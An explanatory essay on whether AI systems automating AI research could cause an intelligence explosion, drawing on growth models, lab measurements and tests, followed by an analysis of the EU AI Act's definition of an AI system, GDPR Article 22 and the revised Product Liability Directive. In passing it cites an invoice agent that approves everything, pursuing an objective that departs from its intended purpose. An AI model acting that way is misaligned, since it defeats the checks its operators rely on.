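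### Good's machine that designs machines

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could design its own successor. He thought the saying that a computer does only what people program it to do had "begun to wear thin" now that programs could play checkers and prove theorems. In his view, the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine that matched a baby to cost many times more, but one that matched the baby Newton to cost only a little extra beyond that. People could educate the resulting machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

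Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it. He guessed that it would happen in 1978. Samuel, who also foresaw machines that program machines, expected human understanding to stay ahead of them, whereas Good thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it probably did not.

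In 1965 Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It might not, as Cunningham and colleagues argue, because each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that better machines would still take longer to find it.

### The tasks that stay slow

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined another obstacle in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the economy needs many different tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines make the automated tasks cheap, so people spend a growing share of their money on the rest. Machines made farming so productive, for example, that it is now a small part of rich economies. An economy could therefore automate most of its tasks and still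 grow at an ordinary rate, because the hard-to-automate tasks limit overall growth.

Tasks that agents cannot improve can limit how much they speed up AI research, just as slow reviews limit how far faster coding can speed up a software release. If training a model involves two processes that use equal resources, and agents make one of them 100 times more efficient but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency does not quite double.

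Aghion and his co-authors did not rule out an explosion. If machines can do every task in research, no human task is left to slow the rest, and whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse a case in which AI does all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies.

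If the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the third takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

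Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of software capability takes 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, doublings of total research. The total must therefore grow by a factor of 2^0.83, or about 1.78.

Starting from 100 units of past research, the total has to reach 178 for the first doubling and about 317 for the second. The first doubling takes 78 units of new research and the second takes 139, again 1.78 times as many. By then the software is twice as capable and does twice as much research a day, so the second doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, times as long as the first. That is about 11 percent less time. In general:

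`time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2`

If r is 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 2.69 and the result is 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Days if r = 1.2 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 0.7 |
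|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 27 | 30 | 40 |
| Third | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Fourth | 21 | 30 | 73 |
| Fifth | 19 | 30 | 98 |

In the first column, the doublings get shorter so fast that the software would become infinitely capable after about nine months. This is impossible, so r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits. In the last column, progress is slowing down, yet the software still becomes 32 times more capable in under ten months. Progress that eventually stops can therefore produce large gains first, and policymakers might have little time to react in either case.

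Past research gives some idea of r. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between about 1 and 4, partly because these estimates leave out improvements in what models can do. But Epoch AI measured image recognition research by counting the people who published papers, and the computing power available to those people was also growing fast. If the added computing power caused much of the progress, r would be lower with a fixed amount of hardware.

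### Scarce computing power and human judgement

The formula assumes that software twice as capable does twice as much research. It may do less, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while the final training of models used only 10 percent.

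To allow for this, let s be the number of times research speed doubles each time software capability doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson's formula is the case where s equals 1. If r is 1.2 but a shortage of computers reduces s from 1 to 0.5, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the last instead of 11 percent less time.

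Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps if small experiments are enough to find good ideas, but less so if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, which keep growing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power, using data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

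The need for human judgement can also reduce s. Suppose r is 3, which is very favourable, but half the time in each research project goes on decisions that only people can make. Better software shortens only the other half. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take about 28, 30 and 34 days. Progress speeds up once, then slows down as people's decisions take up a growing share of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

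It is unclear how long such decisions will need people. Anthropic describes choosing which problems are worth working on as a task for its most senior staff. But Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50 percent of the time. This is evidence about only part of the bottleneck, because choices between options within a research project are easier to compare than choices about what a laboratory should study next year.

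According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Epoch AI developed the scale used for this figure, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains it.

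| Level | What it means | Anthropic's work in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or higher |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without people | None |

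Anthropic used its own models to measure how much of its internal AI research and development AI does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how much of it AI did. Because the raters are copies of one model, they may all make the same mistake. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

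Crossing a threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. If a model gets slightly better at many tasks that were just short of "leads", the share of tasks rated "leads" can jump from 1 to 26 percent without a similar jump in the amount of research. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances, so its rise is compatible with Anthropic's separate report that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A laboratory can hand over a quarter of its tasks and still have to wait for computers and for people's decisions.

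The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents still worked under human direction. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share excludes failed tasks, so agents successfully completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length on their own. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

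By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* stresses that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed idea adds a full day to the total. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had far more computing power than before. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

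### Tests of research from start to finish

Outside researchers have tested results rather than activity. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, reports on four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the attempts showed a range of weaknesses, both in research taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate. In 2025, Chenglei Si and co-authors found that researchers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's. The two findings are compatible, because an idea can seem promising and still fail when tested.

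METR tested six AI models on a contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. Each further 1 percent gain had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR gave each AI model an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, while METR's very uncertain estimate is that people would have achieved a gain of about 4 percent for the same money.

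Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. With a new robot, the pickers get many apples at once, then have to climb for the rest or wait for a taller robot. Agents may therefore look impressive on code that nobody has optimised but add little to code that experts have worked on for years.

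The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. According to OpenAI's own classifier, success rates on tasks its researchers gave to agents generally rose between January and July. But those researchers chose what to delegate and may have learned which tasks agents do well. A fixed set of tasks avoids that problem but may miss new uses that researchers find for agents.

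### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough estimate, starting with the return to research, which corresponds to r. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of ability, and a 2024 estimate put its growth at about threefold a year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had each grown at about that rate too. Research inputs and results were therefore growing at the same rate, which gives a return of 1.

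The Epoch Capabilities Index measures a model's ability by combining many test results into one score. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, progress would accelerate by itself only if those 4.5 points doubled the amount of effective research, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

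The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and Opus 4.8. In an Anthropic survey, staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply research by about 1.5 instead of the required 2.

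Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Staff surveys on this subject are hard to trust. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, wording and imprecise questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would amount to only about 4 percent per point.

The conclusion is more sensitive to the return to research than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. If the return were 1.8 instead of 1, a gain of 9 percent per point would be roughly enough, and 1.8 is well within Epoch AI's range for image recognition. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.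 It probably increased that share because the agents were becoming more useful.

The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback had not yet become self-sustaining, but weak evidence about the following year. Two of the researchers wrote for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### From faster research to faster growth

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. Agents could become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check but improve slowly at work where success is harder to measure. That would produce remarkable software and speed up AI research and perhaps mathematics, but economic growth would remain fairly ordinary.

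More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which can pay for the computers and data needed to produce still more capable models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added such economic feedback to a growth model. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

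Acemoglu's forecast of roughly 1.5 percent over ten years leaves out this feedback. He multiplied a fixed share of tasks by a fixed saving, so in his calculation AI does not speed up its own improvement. That simplification is sensible only if the feedback is weak. So far, the wider economy looks more like his forecast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

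People can also stop the process. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Telling a strong tool from a self-sustaining process

Suppose a laboratory used to take 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency. It adopts agents, keeps the same staff and computers, and the next three doublings take 6, 7 and 8 months. The agents made research much faster but did not keep making it faster, so they are a strong tool. If the doublings instead took 6, 5.4 and 4.8 months, the process would be self-sustaining, at least for the time being.

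No leading laboratory keeps its staff and computers constant, so faster progress alone does not show that automating research caused the speedup. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A laboratory could take less time over each doubling of its efficiency simply because it had more computers.

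It would be more informative for a company to randomly assign research teams its newest model or the previous one, with equal computing power and deadlines, and compare how much each group improved model training. The share of code that AI writes would not be a suitable measure, because a team can produce more code without finding a better method. If the newer model scored one point higher on the index, the threshold would be about 15 percent more progress, or less if the return to research is above 1.

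Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run such trials and to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide spending between researchers, data, experiments and agents. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. Their answers would be guesses but would help show whether computing power is the bottleneck.

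One result above the threshold could still come from a temporary burst of progress, in which a new model makes improvements that its predecessor could not. The company would have to repeat the experiment with several successive models, and test them on work that nobody can score automatically, to find out whether the gains were lasting and whether they extended beyond AI research.

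## Where European law draws the line

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies only to AI systems and the general-purpose models behind many of them, so companies that sell or use software in the EU need to know whether it counts as an AI system. The Act's definition is the closest European law comes to a test of whether software works out its own steps, though in practice the classification depends more on whether the software learned.

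### The definition, element by element

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, which the table applies to a payroll script that multiplies each employee's hours by an hourly rate, deducts tax and sends the payments.

| Wording | What it requires | Does the payroll script qualify? |
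|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software | Yes |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people | Arguably |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Nothing, since learning during use is optional | Not needed |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal in the code, or one that people can deduce from the system's behaviour | Arguably |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | More than following rules that people wrote | No |
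| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A result of one of these kinds | Arguably |
| Influence on "physical or virtual environments" | Some effect outside the program | Yes |

The autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. Under the guidelines, a system has some independence if people supply the inputs and it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. A payroll script roughly meets this test, because an employer enters the hours and the script calculates the pay.

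Under the definition, an AI system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be. A spam filter that its developers trained once and then froze can still be an AI system.

The element on objectives is also broad. Under the guidelines, a system's objectives can differ from its intended purpose (the use its provider has in mind), as with the invoice agent that approves everything.

That leaves inference as the main criterion for what counts as an AI system. Recital 12, one of the Act's explanatory introductory paragraphs, uses the word in two senses. One is obtaining outputs, which happens mainly while people use the system. The other is deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which happens mainly while people build it. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", such as the payroll script.

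But the recital also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode what they know and the program reasons from it. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis worked this way, combining rules supplied by doctors to reach a conclusion about a patient. Since people defined all the rules, the recital appears to include a kind of system it has just excluded.

### What the Commission leaves out

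The European Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025 and issued the final version in July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They warn against applying the definition mechanically and describe four kinds of software that may fall outside it.

Basic data processing follows fixed instructions, as when a database lists everyone who bought a product last month. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb that people write for problems too large to solve exactly. Simple prediction includes methods like using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. The Commission also leaves out some systems that improve mathematical optimisation, even if they contain machine learning. One example is a system that predicts traffic on a satellite network so that the operator can allocate power and bandwidth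 more efficiently.

The Commission reasons that such systems can infer only "in a narrow manner" because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output.

### Four programs

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) proposes a scale for the borderline cases. At level 0, people fix everything. At level 1, people choose a formula and the system uses data to set the numbers in it. At level 2, the system also uses data to select among structures that people listed beforehand, such as which factors to include. At level 3, the system builds the structure itself from data, as when a program learns a decision tree. At level 4, as in language models, the system also learns how to represent its inputs. The scale covers only learning systems, so it does not help classify expert systems or other logic-based programs.

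| Program | Where its behaviour comes from | Level | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll script | Rules that people wrote | 0 | No |
| Chess program with hand-written scoring | A search procedure and scoring rules that people wrote | Not covered | No, according to the guidelines, but doubtful |
| Checkers program that learns its weights | A formula that people wrote, with weights from play | 1 or 2 | Probably |
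| Language-model agent | Parameters fitted to data | 4 | Yes |

The guidelines use almost exactly this chess program as an example of classical heuristics. It looks ahead with minimax and scores positions by rules, without learning from data. Yet the guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based approaches that count as AI, and minimax is a search method. The 2026 amendments to the Act add to the doubt because their list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes one for AI systems based on search and optimisation. A chess company could reasonably rely on the guidelines' specific example, but a court would not have to follow it.

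Samuel's checkers program is easier to classify. It selected which terms to use in its formula as well as their weights, which puts it at level 2. Its method is also close to reinforcement learning, which the guidelines count as an AI technique. A program that only fitted the weights in a fixed formula would be at level 1, where the answer is much less certain.

An agent built on a language model clearly meets the definition, but so does a workflow that uses the same model to sort invoices into six departments. The Commission would exclude the chess program, even though it works out a sequence of moves that nobody wrote, and would include a spam filter, which plans nothing. The definition therefore separates learned systems from written rules more reliably than it separates generated plans from instructions written in advance.

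### Points on a credit scorecard

Level 1 matters because banks often use it to decide who gets a loan. In an example from Poretschkin, a monthly income of 4,000 is worth −3 points. An applicant gets 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late, −13 for having one, and −29 for having two or more. With that income, the possible totals are 5, −16 and −32, which anyone can check by hand. But the points come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that fits weights to past cases.

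The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, which suggests that lawmakers expected the rules to cover it. But the guidelines mention logistic regression in the passage on optimisation, which describes models that "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. Recital 12, though, treats the capacity to infer as what goes beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin finds two possible readings. If the passage excludes regression models, level 1 may fall outside the Act and level 2 is uncertain. If fitting a formula to data counts as deriving a model, the Act covers level 1.

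The drafting history can support either reading. The first draft listed AI techniques, including statistical methods, and critics objected that the list would cover a great deal of conventional software. A later draft dropped the list but named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The final definition names no techniques.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues for the broader reading of the AI Act's definition. The guidelines on that definition distinguish between making a system compute more efficiently, as when speeding up a weather simulation, and adjusting how it makes decisions. The Council thinks the Act covers using regression to judge who qualifies for public assistance, because that falls in the second category. This reading is more convincing because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk,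 and the narrower reading would exclude regression, one of the main ways of doing it.

The Council also objects to two of the Commission's tests. The guidelines suggest that years of established use can indicate basic data processing, but the age of a method has no bearing on whether it infers. Samuel's method of learning weights, for example, dates from the 1950s. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this would let a company escape the Act because its expensive model predicts no better than an average.

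Lawyers had similar complaints. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the guidelines had worsened the recital's contradictions about rules written by people.

### What depends on the answer

The Act attaches few duties to most AI systems, and the Commission says the vast majority will have none. Once something counts as an AI system, its duties depend on what people use it for. An invoice agent is an AI system, but paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. The checkers program is even less likely to face duties.

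The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, meet cybersecurity requirements and show that the system complies. A bank whose scorecard falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system has none of these duties under the Act, regardless of how the scorecard affects applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the definition of an AI system. The dates below come from its text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

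| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The original bans on certain practices, and training staff to understand AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

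The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take steps to help their employees understand AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Older systems get further relief. If a bank puts a scorecard into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the bank later changes the scorecard's design significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

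### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then usually ask for a human to review the decision.

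This test does not depend on the technique used. If a bank refuses loans automatically, it doesn't matter whether staff chose the points on the scorecard or a computer fitted them. A payroll script that withheld an employee's wages over a missing timesheet might well fall under Article 22, although it is clearly outside the AI Act.

The word "solely" leaves a gap in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, because a company could have an employee approve every result without thinking about it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a bank may have to comply with both.

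### Liability for all software

The revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, including over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

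Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Suppose one app calculates insulin doses from a doctor's formula and another uses a trained model. If a dangerous dose from either app injures a patient, the patient has to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not which kind of app it was.

Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that a court deciding whether a product is defective will consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after deployment. Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that a defect arose only after the sale if it comes from software, including updates, that they still control. An app that was safe when sold but later learned to recommend dangerous doses could therefore leave its maker liable.

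Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This helps a patient who cannot inspect a trained model, but it helps just as much when the company is withholding a badly written formula.

The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim compensation, so it would not have helped Knight Capital or Hugging Face. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data, but not the unfair refusal of a loan.

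The directive also needs national laws to take effect between private parties, and member states have been slow to pass them. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted such a law by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government had said it would meet the deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

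### Technique or effect

The argument for regulating by technique predates today's agents. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, recalls that the European Parliament worried in 2017 about robots that learn from their own experience and act in ways nobody can foresee. The Commission later proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Parliament's worry remains reasonable. Nobody can read an agent's steps in advance, so it makes sense to require documentation and tests instead. These duties would be excessive for most ordinary software, which is why critics attacked the first draft of the AI Act as too broad. Laws about effects can also come too late. A right to compensation gives companies a reason to be careful, but nobody can claim until the patient has suffered the overdose.

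The main argument for regulating software by its effects is that simple rules can do serious harm, as they did at Knight Capital. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the harm is the same whether a manager or software chose the points used to score the application.

Companies can also design around a definition based on technique. A bank could fit a scorecard to its data, then have a committee adopt nearly the same points as its own policy. The bank could claim that people had defined the rules, even though applicants would get nearly the same decisions as before. The claim would have some support, since Poretschkin finds that human experts' role in development can significantly affect whether a system infers. A court might reject it because the committee took its numbers from a model, but someone would first have to discover that.

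If a company avoids the definition by replacing an opaque model with rules that an auditor can read, the law has still made the software easier to check. But the bank's applicants gain little from this unless some law also requires the bank to check whether its rules are fair.

Lawmakers therefore have more reason to consider software's effect when deciding which software needs checking, and its technique when deciding how to check it. The AI Act already partly follows this division. Its amended data rules require developers of high-risk systems to meet quality standards for training, validation and testing data if they train a model, but only for testing data if they do not. A bank should have to test its scorecard for unfair refusals however it chose the points, but a rule about training data is useful only if the bank trained a model.
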